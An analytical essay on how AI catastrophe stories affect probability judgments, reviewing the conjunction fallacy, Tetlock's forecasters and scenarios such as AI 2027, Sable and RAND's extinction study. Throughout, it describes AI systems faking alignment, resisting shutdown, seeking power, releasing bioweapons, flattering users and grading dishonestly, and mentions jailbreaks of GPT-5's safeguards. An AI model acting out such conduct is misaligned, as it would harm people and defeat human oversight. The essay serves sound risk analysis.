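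Anyone who writes a chain of steps should explain why each step is necessary and estimate what happens if it fails. Carlsmith's chain leaves out some routes to disaster, so his result is a lower bound on the risk. The survival stories may leave out some routes to safety, which would make the risk they imply too high. Soares advises writing a chain for each side and reconciling them. If someone gets 5% for disaster from one and 22.5% for survival from the other, at least one set of answers is wrong, because the two should add up to 100%. Splitting a step into parts is another check. Someone who gives a step 40%, then divides it into three parts and gives each 50%, has lowered their estimate to 12.5% without learning anything.

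A chain is more useful for finding out where two people disagree. On the six premises, Soares's total is about 13 times Carlsmith's, and a factor of more than five comes from just two of them. Soares gave 90% where Carlsmith gave 40% to safe systems being much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and 95% against 40% to a trillion-dollar disaster growing into the loss of all human power. (Soares had a somewhat broader class of dangerous systems in mind, so the comparison is rough.)

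Part of that second disagreement is about how governments respond to a frightening accident. Carlsmith thought that if an AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, countries might ban the research and threaten to bomb one another's computing centres. Soares agreed that they might, but thought it very unlikely that an AI would be able to kill so many people yet fail to kill everyone. He expected people to waste any smaller warning, as he thought they had wasted Covid by not even banning experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith pointed to the strong reaction against nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

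## Does telling a story distort the judgment of its probability?

Each probability in a chain of steps is somebody's estimate, and the way a writer describes an event can change how likely it seems. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) showed this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They tested more than 3,000 people, using dozens of problems in which one answer was a more detailed version of another. By the conjunction rule, the detailed version can't be more probable, but people often judged that it was. Psychologists call this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*.

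### Linda and the invasion of Poland

In the best-known problem, Tversky and Kahneman told 142 undergraduates about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. When asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, 85% of the students chose the second, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

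In another group, 57% still rated the feminist version as more likely when the first option described a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". So the error doesn't seem to come only from taking "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, which would make the students' answer correct. When asked which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% chose the feminist version. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error on a rating scale. The error almost disappeared when Linda was described only as a "31-year-old woman". People seem to have judged how well each answer fitted the description instead of how probable it was.

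Professional knowledge did little to stop people from judging a combination more likely than one of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 doctors to rank a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood, including an unusual symptom alone and the same symptom together with a typical one. On average, 91% of the doctors who saw both options ranked the pair as more likely.

The experiment closest to AI scenarios took place in July 1982 at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, with 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, so adding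 the invasion more than tripled the estimate. Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have read the first as "suspension but no invasion".

That design doesn't rule out Nick Tarleton's defence that the forecasters who read about Poland had learned something. But his defence can't explain the Linda results, because those participants saw both answers. It also can't explain how students answered a problem about a man chosen at random from a health survey. 58% of them thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. When the person over 55 was a different, unrelated man, only 29% made the corresponding error. The two facts were as common as before, but one no longer seemed to explain the other.

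Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people judge a story's probability by starting from how likely its ending would be if the earlier events happened, because that is the more natural question to ask. Suppose an invasion has a 1% chance and would lead to a break in relations 40% of the time. The probability of both is 0.4%, but a reader who starts from 40% may not adjust nearly far enough.

A detail also seems to have more effect when readers wouldn't have thought of it themselves. Adding a dramatic rise in oil prices to a forecast of a 30% fall in American oil consumption raised the average estimate only from 0.22% to 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman guessed that the effect was smaller because anyone who imagines such a fall already thinks of high prices.

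These experiments show that a causal story can make an outcome seem more likely to professional forecasters, even when the story adds a condition that the outcome doesn't need. They don't show how often people make this mistake in ordinary life, because Tversky and Kahneman designed the problems to produce it.

### Why the parts add up to more than the whole

Kahneman and Tversky also described a mental shortcut they called the *simulation heuristic*, in which people judge an event's likelihood by how easily they can imagine a way for it to happen. This often works, because common events tend to be easy to imagine. It fails when a specific event is easier to imagine than the broad class it belongs to.

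The 1983 paper found a similar failure in memory. Given a minute, students listed an average of 6.4 seven-letter words ending in "ing", but only 2.9 with "n" as the sixth letter. Every word in the first group belongs to the second, but the ending "ing" makes words easier to recall. Similarly, a reader can imagine much more from a story about a particular ministry that can no longer run its computers without AI than from the phrase "humans permanently lose control".

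Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general explanation. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different figures. Each description has a certain amount of *support*, roughly the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. If *s* stands for support, the judged probability of A as opposed to B is

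P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

*Unpacking* a general description means replacing it with a list of its parts, which usually increases its support. For example, "death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident" describes the same deaths as "accidental death", but brings more of them to mind. Suppose that "accidental death" has a support of 2 and "death from any other cause" has 8. The judged chance that a death was accidental is then 2/10, or 20%. If the list raises the support for accidents to 3.5, the chance rises to 3.5/11.5, or about 30%. If unpacking the other causes instead raises their support to 14, the chance falls from 20% to 2/16, or 12.5%.

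The same arithmetic explains how the probabilities people give to a set of alternatives can add up to more than 100%. For example, four possible outcomes might each have a support of 1 when named, while any three of them have a support of only 1.5 when lumped together as "everything else". A person who judges the outcomes one at a time then gives each a probability of 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%, for a total of 160%. This can't happen with only two outcomes, because the formula makes their probabilities add up to 100%.

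Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed the theory's main predictions that unpacking an outcome raises its judged probability and unpacking the alternatives lowers it. The effect was stronger when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies. But the theory doesn't cover every case. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found judged probabilities that added up to more or less than the rules of probability allow, even for pairs of outcomes whose probabilities should have added up exactly.

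The wording of an argument about AI can therefore shift a reader's estimate, and so can the choice of which side to split into steps. Listing ten detailed routes to disaster alongside only "or things go well" will tend to raise the reader's estimate of the probability of disaster.

### Tetlock's experts and the break-up of Canada

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found the same inflation among political experts. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected their forecasts for almost 20 years and compared them with what happened. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and they averaged 12 years of experience. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they barely did better than someone who gave each of three possible outcomes the same chance.

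The experts' style of thinking did predict their accuracy. Those who combined many smaller ideas, distrusted grand theories and changed their minds more readily made better forecasts than those who applied one big idea everywhere. Tetlock called the first group *foxes* and the second *hedgehogs*, terms he borrowed from Isaiah Berlin.

Scenario consultants claim that imagining a wider range of futures cures overconfidence, and Tetlock tested this on some of his experts. One exercise, around the time of Quebec's independence referendum, was about Canada. The experts first judged whether the country would break up, and their probabilities added up to 1.0, as they should. They then judged many scenarios that combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of bitterness. These probabilities added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among the foxes.

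The foxes' willingness to take each branch seriously usually helped them, but here it apparently hurt them. As they pictured one branch, it became harder to keep the others in mind. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Mind Wide Open*, adds that foxes who specialised in the subject made the largest errors. Hedgehogs did better because they scoffed at odd possibilities. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of the book, reports that more detail inflated the probabilities further, and that stories of change inflated them more than stories in which things stayed the same.

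The usual remedy is to scale the answers down until they add up to 100%, which removes the contradiction but not necessarily the bias. Suppose an expert starts with an 80% chance that Canada stays together and a 20% chance that it breaks up. After the exercise, the branches in which it stays together total 90%, and the more numerous branches in which it breaks up total 68%. (These figures are made up to match the average total of 158%.) Dividing both by 1.58 gives 57% and 43%, so the chance of a break-up has more than doubled even though the answers add up to 100% again.

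Something like this seems to have happened to the foxes. When they learned of their error, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, but foxes moved towards the proportions they had reached during the exercise. After the correction, the foxes were no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

The inflated totals are stronger evidence of distortion than the loss of accuracy, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to 209%, whatever happens later. Accuracy does depend on what happens later, and in the exercises on Canada and the Japanese economy that Collins and Caplan describe, the experts raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. Anything that makes people take change more seriously will look harmful when change doesn't come. If Canada had broken up, the foxes might have looked far-sighted. LeCompte therefore calls the evidence on accuracy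 limited.

### When unpacking corrects an estimate

A higher estimate after unpacking isn't always worse, since the list may include routes people had missed. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome was feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities.

They also identified a bias in the opposite direction. People tend to favour an outcome that requires a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, over an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. Success is easy to tell as a story because it follows one path, whereas failure could follow any of hundreds. Someone who judges an AI laboratory's safety plan by how smoothly it reads will therefore tend to be too optimistic, and spelling out the ways it could fail is a sensible correction.

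Later research suggests that forecasters can learn to use scenarios without being misled by them. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, describes a tournament that trained participants for less than an hour a year in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. The scenario training taught people to consider best and worst cases and identify what drives events, but also to make their probabilities add up to 100%. Collins considers the training a rare success because few attempts to correct people's biases have improved their decisions.

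Small changes to a question can also help. In another version of the health survey, Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of students gave the second a higher figure. The error rate fell to 25% when they asked how many out of 100 men fitted each description, and to 11% when they also had students estimate beforehand how many of the men were over 55. A scenario writer could similarly ask readers how likely the outcome is by any route before asking how likely the story is.

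### Stories as a substitute for probabilities

All these experiments use probability as the correct standard and count departures from it as mistakes. Johnson, Bilovich and Tuckett, in *Conviction Narrative Theory*, doubt that this standard suits many important decisions. They are concerned with *radical uncertainty*, in which nobody can list all the possible outcomes or give them probabilities. They quote the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who observed that nobody could have discussed the probability of inventing the wheel beforehand, because describing the wheel would have meant inventing it.

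Johnson and his colleagues use a burglar to show what ordinary decision theory demands. He thinks he has a 20% chance of being caught, which he values at −8, and an 80% chance of getting away, which he values at +3. The expected value of the burglary is

0.2 × (−8) + 0.8 × 3 = +0.8

so he should go ahead. If the chance of being caught were 30%, the result would be −0.3 and he should stay at home. A real burglar standing outside a dark house has no obvious way to tell 20% from 30%.

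On their theory, people in this position choose a story that feels right as an explanation of what they know. They use it to imagine what would follow from each choice, and act on how they feel about the imagined result. Stories also let them justify the decision to others and stick to it. Early in a pandemic, for example, governments might think of the new virus as a kind of flu or a kind of plague, and each story leads to different policies.

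AI involves this kind of uncertainty. If Johnson and his colleagues are right, a reader of an AI scenario decides which account of the present to believe, and may never form a probability that the story could distort.

The paper drew more than two dozen published commentaries. The most damaging objection is that people who think in stories can't list every possibility either, so this limitation gives no reason to prefer stories to probabilities. Other commentators argued that fragments of a story can bias a decision even when they explain little, predict nothing and stir no feelings, which suggests that people often don't go through the full process of explaining, imagining and feeling. Another commentator argued that high stakes call for flexibility about stories more than conviction.

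Even if conviction narrative theory describes how people decide, a story isn't more likely to be true because it feels right. The conjunction rule also still applies when the numbers are uncertain. Tversky and Kahneman point out that it holds in several systems that don't require a single precise probability, including those that use only upper and lower limits. Someone who refuses to put any number on a break in relations still contradicts themselves if they think it less likely than an invasion followed by a break. Tetlock's results are another reason to keep using numbers, because the foxes were consistently more accurate than the hedgehogs, which would be hard to explain if probabilities for political events meant nothing.

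### Two effects that pull in opposite directions

Critics complain that vivid details make AI scenarios too believable, while people who write them worry that a single silly detail will make readers dismiss the whole danger. Both can happen, but they are separate effects, and the evidence is stronger for one than for the other.

The experiments on Poland, the heart attacks and Canada support the first complaint. A plausible cause makes a story seem more likely than it is, and sometimes more likely than the ending alone.

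The second effect would be a different mistake, in which a reader finds the nanobots in a story absurd and then lowers their estimate that AI will cause a catastrophe by any route. Tversky and Kahneman found that an ill-fitting detail lowers belief in the story that contains it. They described a dull accountant type called Bill, and participants judged "Bill is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby" to be less probable than either half. That is correct reasoning about one description, but it isn't evidence of whether readers then doubt the broader class of events.

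The simulation heuristic does predict the second effect, since a story that is hard to imagine should make its outcome seem less likely. Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested this in 1985 with an invented disease. Students who tried to imagine catching it rated their chances of getting it higher if the symptoms were easy to picture, and lower if they were vague and strange. This is some support, but an illness with odd symptoms differs a lot from an AI scenario with one weak step in an otherwise convincing plot. Christiano's remark that authors expect readers to use a mistake against their whole view may well be accurate, but it reports what authors fear and doesn't measure how readers react.

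### What happens to readers of AI warnings

Recent studies of AI warnings mostly test arguments, events or general messages, so they provide little evidence about the effect of stories. The largest reported change followed a Harvard event in March 2026 about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared 89 people's answers from before and after it. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised it and 20% lowered it. The median estimate afterwards was 70%.

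These people had chosen to attend, and Soares was reporting on the effects of an event about his own book. They also heard a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session, so nobody can tell how much the book's story contributed. The experts at Harvard resisted, although expertise made the inflation worse in Tetlock's exercise. This may be because Tetlock's experts were imagining branches they hadn't considered before, while those at Harvard had probably heard the arguments already. That would fit the small effect of oil prices in 1982.

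A survey of about 570 people by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, found much smaller changes. According to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, arguments for existential risk presented alone raised people's estimates by an average of 1.3%. When counterarguments appeared beside them, people lowered their estimates more often than they raised them. Whether people answered with a text box, slider or buttons also changed the results, so a shift of this size is hard to interpret.

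Other research measures worry or willingness to act. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed different accounts of AI to more than 10,000 people. Neuroscience News reported that stories of future catastrophe raised concern, but that participants remained more worried about present harms such as bias and disinformation. In the University of Zurich's April 2025 announcement of the study, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that jobs, relationships and mental health move the public more than extinction does. A person can think extinction fairly likely and still do nothing about it, so neither result shows how the messages affected anyone's estimate of the probability.

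In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts each read one of four randomly assigned texts, including a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Random assignment is an improvement on a before-and-after survey, but the texts differ in their authors and arguments as well as their vividness, so this design can't isolate the effect of telling a story.

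An experiment could test whether storytelling distorts probability judgments by giving one group a scenario, a second group the same claims as a plain list, and a third group the scenario with one absurd step added. A fourth group would read nothing. Everyone would then estimate the chance that humans permanently lose control by any route. The difference between the first two groups' estimates would measure the effect of storytelling, and comparing the first and third would show whether one bad detail discredits the whole class of scenarios.

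## What happened when people wrote the stories out?

Researchers, critics and a think tank have written detailed accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe and argued over them in public. The arguments usually made clear which step the two sides disagreed about. In a few cases, writing the story changed its author's mind, but no story settled how likely a catastrophe is.

The best-known early stories are short. In 2019 Christiano described a world that hands more and more decisions to AI systems trained to hit measurable targets, until people can no longer steer it. In 2021 the researcher Andrew Critch imagined automated companies that trade with one another and gradually stop serving people. In 2022 the essayist Gwern Branwen wrote about a single AI that escapes and takes over quickly. Researchers who compared seven takeover stories noticed that fast and slow ones need different assumptions.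 A writer has to explain how AI became so capable so suddenly if it takes over within days, or why people keep using it despite accidents if the takeover lasts years.

### *AI 2027* and its two endings

The AI Futures Project published a much longer story, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI. In February 2027 China steals a model called Agent-2, and during that year AI overtakes people at every task. OpenBrain then learns that its most capable model, Agent-4, is misaligned, and the story splits in two.

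In the "race" ending, OpenBrain presses on because it fears losing to China. AI systems build robots and factories on a huge scale. In mid-2030 an AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons that spread unnoticed, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors. In the "slowdown" ending, the government brings in outside researchers, and OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and returns to designs whose reasoning people can read. The superintelligence that follows is loyal to a committee of company leaders and officials.

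The *AI 2027* team wrote the story one period at a time without aiming for a particular ending, then threw it away and did the same again. They drew on about 25 table-top exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the race ending first, and the hopeful one was harder to write, according to Kokotajlo and Lifland's notes, because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. That difficulty is some evidence of what the team expected, but it is weak evidence about the world because the same people's assumptions went into both endings.

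As a story, "AI 2027" has to address questions that a general warning can skip. In the story's early 2027, for example, the White House is almost the only body that can still stop OpenBrain. A footnote explains that Congress and the courts can't because they are too slow, too divided or too deferential to the President, and too poorly informed about what is going on. Readers who think American institutions would cope can dispute that specific claim.

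### Would the defenders have the same technology?

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepts the story's technology but disputes its ending. He expects superhuman AI later than 2027, but sets that disagreement aside. He objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are, even though medicine in the same story has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit our buildings with air filters and virus sensors.

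He puts rough numbers on this. Epidemiologists describe how contagious a disease is by its *basic reproduction number*, the number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak dies out if defences bring the number of new infections per patient below 1. Buterin guesses that better air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together that makes

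4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

A measles patient can infect about 15 people, so these defences would reduce the figure to 15/18, or about 0.8. The calculation assumes that the three measures don't overlap. It also uses natural diseases, and a superintelligence could design one that is more contagious or harder to detect. Buterin answers that the defences needn't be perfect, because a high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already has a strong position to lose. He admits that they wouldn't stop mosquito-sized killer drones, though he thinks drones couldn't deliver such a sudden, clean victory.

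Buterin's argument also requires that local police and security forces not all be controlled by Consensus-1, that Consensus-1 be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and that it be unable to talk people out of defending themselves. He is most confident about hacking, since software companies with access to similar AI could find the flaws in their programs before releasing them. If a hundred million superintelligent copies can't write secure code, he says, then superintelligence is much less powerful than *AI 2027* depicts. He wants people to have their own loyal AI assistants to help them resist persuasion.

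The first condition seems the most doubtful. In the story, Consensus-1 grows out of a bargain between the misaligned American and Chinese AI systems, so the second-strongest AI doesn't protect people from the strongest. If rival companies train their systems in similar ways, the same flaw could turn many of the defending AIs against people at once. Even if the plague failed, people wouldn't regain the economy and armies they had already lost. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether competing AI systems would protect people from rival systems or make a deal with those rivals.

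That question affects policy now. Many people who worry about AI hope that one careful company will get far ahead and build a safe system first. Buterin thinks this could make everyone less safe, because nobody else could resist if the leader's AI turned out misaligned. He still favours slowing down superintelligence, but he also wants the technology to spread widely enough to keep a balance of power. José Luis Ricón had made part of this case in 2022 in Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, where he argued that people can lower the odds of AI beating humanity by making the world harder to take over. He came to that view after writing short stories without nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement or superhuman manipulation, in which he found that AI that was fast and planned well was still dangerous.

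The AI Futures Project has since explored a more competitive world in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). Several companies were close to the lead at the start of 2026, so the scenario gives OpenBrain two rivals, each only a month behind. It also changes how Agent-4 responds when OpenBrain tries to shut it down. Buterin contributed to two alternative scenarios from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes hopeful uses of technology. Neither side has persuaded the other, but both can now change one assumption at a time and see how the outcome changes.

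### The curve behind the date

A computational physicist examined the calculations behind the story's date rather than its ending. The team had based part of its forecast on *time horizons*, which measure the length of task an AI can complete by how long the task would take a skilled person. They started from a horizon of 15 minutes in 2025, at an 80% success rate, and assumed that it would double in 4.5 months. They gave about a 40% chance that later doublings would each take the same time, and a similar chance that each would take 10% less time than the one before.

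The physicist pointed out that the second curve has a strange property. An infinite number of doublings takes only a finite time:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting length. Lifland's threshold for a superhuman programmer was a horizon of ten years, or roughly 20,000 working hours. A horizon that starts at 15 minutes reaches that threshold after about 16 doublings, or 37 months. Starting at 15 *nanoseconds*, which is 60 billion times shorter, adds only about eight months.

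This means that the choice of curve largely determines the date. The curve might still fit well enough for a few years, but the physicist found the team's reasons for choosing it weak. One reason was that going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier for people than going from one-day to two-day tasks. He doubted this, writing that an amateur can often get through a week's work with tutorials, but a year-long project needs someone with years of experience.

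Lifland checked the critique for errors before it came out, accepted parts of it and agreed to drop one of his arguments. He had also produced a new version of the model that addressed some of the objections. The team's forecast of November 2026 is based mainly on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

Someone could accept this criticism, Buterin's, or both. If the physicist is right, the events of 2027 might happen in 2032 and still end the same way. Buterin could be right even if the AI arrives on schedule, because people might survive it.

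### A rewrite that went wrong in 2028

Few people took up the *AI 2027* team's offer of prizes for alternative scenarios. One entrant thought human misuse would cause a disaster before superintelligence could. In his scenario, somebody uses AI to release an engineered virus in late 2028. Kokotajlo thanked him for taking up the challenge and said the story began somewhat plausibly but became implausible in early 2028.

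Another reader, summarising Kokotajlo's comments, said the difficulty was that a misaligned AI wouldn't cause a visible disaster early on. If it misbehaves openly, its developers will notice and train the behaviour away. If it is only pretending to be aligned, it has no reason to do anything obviously harmful until it is ready to take over. The reader also doubted that people would use AI to cause one. An AI company that was losing the race could negotiate a merger and keep some power, and terrorists would have to steal a capable model, because they couldn't count on one that somebody else controlled.

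The story's author replied that a drug company might release a virus to sell the antidote, and that terrorists could trick a public model into helping. He cited OpenAI's report that testers had found 46 ways around GPT-5's safeguards. OpenAI thought only three could give practical help with a biological weapon, and said it had blocked those.

The dilemma is a good objection to scenarios in which a rogue AI reveals its intentions early, but it leaves out systems that neither hide bad intentions competently nor misbehave obviously. An AI could do serious damage by pursuing an ordinary instruction too hard, without any plan to take over. The dilemma also has no bearing on misuse, where the author and his critics could at least agree that the question was how much help a determined person can get from a model.

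### The virus in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares's September 2025 book contains a much simpler story. A company called Galvanic develops an AI, Sable, which looks for ways to gain power. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Sable designs a very contagious virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, knowing that people will turn to AI for cures.

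When AI in Context retold the Sable story in a 40-minute video, it cut parts of the plot and removed abilities that the best existing models didn't have, such as reasoning in raw numbers instead of words. Its *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the changes. The ending stayed the same without these details, so a reader who rejects the story because of them has not found a flaw in the warning.

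Sable also has to want something, and that step is much harder to replace. The central objection in Changing Lanes' *Book Review* is that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. Without that premise, Sable has no reason to seek power, whichever weapon it might use.

When the reviewer republished his review, he added some evidence against his own position. Anthropic had asked AI models to grade transcripts. When it told them that a negative verdict would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, about 74% of their verdicts were positive. When it told them that a positive verdict would lead to the punishment, only 3% were. The models seem to have cared more about the consequences than about grading accurately, which is a kind of wanting. This makes it harder to say that AI systems want nothing. But wanting to spare someone from punishment is very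 different from wanting power, and the experiment doesn't show that AI systems' wants would lead them to get rid of people.

Other critics objected to the way the book argues. Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that almost every chapter is a story or opens with one, and that an extended metaphor is difficult to rebut. The company has a commercial reason to want AI development to continue, but any reader can check its description of the book. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, also found examples that didn't quite make sense and premises that weren't fully explained. A reply, *Contra Collier on IABIED*, points out that plenty of critics had found specific claims to dispute, from scaling laws to the speed of neurons, but those claims are part of the book's general argument. The virus made the danger easier to picture,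 but whether Sable would want to release it depends on earlier chapters.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Journalists still tend to answer "how exactly?" in general terms. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), for instance, a rogue AI might copy itself, resist shutdown, and then build weapons or cripple infrastructure. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at the RAND Corporation tried to be more precise in a May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*.

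In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the scientist Michael Vermeer described the method he and his colleagues used. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction, since survivors might rebuild.

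| Method | Main obstacle | What the team concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | The world's 12,000 or so warheads can't hit everyone, ruin all farmland or raise as much ash as the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs | They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Engineered pathogens | Isolated communities would cut themselves off, and AI would have to reach them | They couldn't rule it out |
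| Heat-trapping gases | Someone would have to make a few hundred megatons without anyone stopping it | Extinction is possible, but AI's role is unclear |

The pathogen case shows how demanding their standard was. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive, and the team thought a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. They thought a combination of pathogens could probably be made almost completely lethal, but an AI would still have to hunt down the people who had hidden.

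The surprising threat came from some industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. An amount smaller than the mass of plastic that people make each year could leave the earth too hot to live on. The team called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. But people could make these gases without AI, so the result is stronger evidence that the gases are dangerous than that AI is.

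The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of causing it, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep going without human maintainers. It couldn't cause extinction by accident. Vermeer says extinction would be very hard to bring about, but that it isn't absurd to think AI could do it, since someone might build a system with all four. He gives no probability, and he was sceptical that such figures help policymakers much.

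Readers can check other stories against the four requirements. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, robots run the economy before the attack begins, so the AI no longer needs human maintainers. An AI that released the same weapons in 2027 would soon lose its electricity.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, thought that RAND had asked the wrong question. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), it argues that conquerors rarely need to kill everybody. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the population. Once an AI had control, it could kill the remaining people by any method and take as long as it liked.

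This is a strong objection to anyone who takes RAND's report as general reassurance. The Rotterdam figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Dutch also faced an invading army that could occupy the country, and an AI would first have to acquire one. A commenter complained that the reply unfairly changed the question, since RAND had deliberately limited itself to extinction. Another told the group that it could have used a concrete example. Both were right, because RAND had worked through three ways to kill everyone, while its critics named an easier route to the same end without working through it.

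RAND has also used stories for the more modest purpose of planning for a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants had to respond to a robot insurgency. Afterwards, the participants wanted faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, sturdier infrastructure and a detailed plan before any crisis. Those preparations may be sensible even if robots never rebel, so participants didn't have to agree on how likely a rebellion was.

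### A disaster with mediocre AI

The physicist who examined the *AI 2027* forecast has also written a disaster story, although he dismisses most others. The AI in his story is less intelligent than people. A firm called Vastum sacks nearly all its architects and lets customers design buildings by talking to a chatbot. A developer uses it to design a block of flats, and the building has a basement that clashes with the pipes, no boiler room and permanent black mould. But the design is so cheap that he still makes a profit, and the tenants have nowhere else to go.

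Companies in other industries also replace their experts with convincing-sounding chatbots, and the few experts who remain can't keep up with the mistakes. People who object look as if they are only protecting their jobs. Eventually an enthusiast at Vastum takes charge of military reform and connects an AI warning system to the nuclear launch system, after the chief executive has asked a chatbot ten times whether this is a good idea. The warning system mistakes escaped balloons for missiles and starts a war that leaves the survivors in Stone Age conditions.

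The RAND team had considered almost the same final step, in which a government deliberately brings AI into nuclear decisions. Their finding that some people would survive a nuclear war also fits the ending. Because the war is an accident, the story doesn't need an AI that wants anything, so it avoids the question that troubled the reviewer of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

Its author doesn't expect it to happen. He thinks the public dislikes technology companies too much to let them go that far, and that the plot works only if a few rich people can ignore voters. Critics should examine that assumption. He still thinks the story is more likely than the usual ones about AI takeover, because it requires much less of the AI and could happen even if the AI were friendly. AI systems are now far more capable than the chatbots he described. He would presumably reply, as he did at the time, that the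 danger remains as long as people's trust in AI grows faster than its abilities.

### Davidson argues against himself

Davidson had complained that the case for gradual disempowerment never explained how the few dozen people at the top could lose power. In the later part of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he tried to explain it himself. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies, with separate systems in the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East, and hundreds of smaller firms adapting these systems for particular customers. In his scenario, the AI systems are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power.

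In this world, anyone who wants to keep up has to use AI that pursues its own pointless projects on the side. People adopt beliefs that make this feel acceptable. Some decide that AI has a right to its preferences, or that it ought to succeed humanity. Others say they don't care what happens in 20 years. People also prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger, so companies gradually stop selling truthful AI. Sensible people invest their money and keep some control for a while, but they disapprove of all this and start fewer AI companies, so their share shrinks. In the end, AI systems keep more than 99% of what they produce for purposes no human values.

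Davidson then had a sceptic ask why the elites don't stop it. He answered that there are hundreds of them, they aren't going to die, and many sincerely deny that anything is being lost. Some refuse to deal with rivals they regard as wicked. They also can't verify one another's promises. To check that a rival country will keep an agreement, each country's AI would have to inspect the code and training data of the other's AI, but neither country will allow this until it trusts the inspecting AI not to pass on its secrets.

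He found this coherent but unlikely. Radical changes in culture often happen because older generations die, and he expects people to live much longer. He also expects power to be in fewer hands, which would make agreement easier. The number of serious competitors therefore matters a great deal to his story, and we can count them, unlike people's future beliefs.

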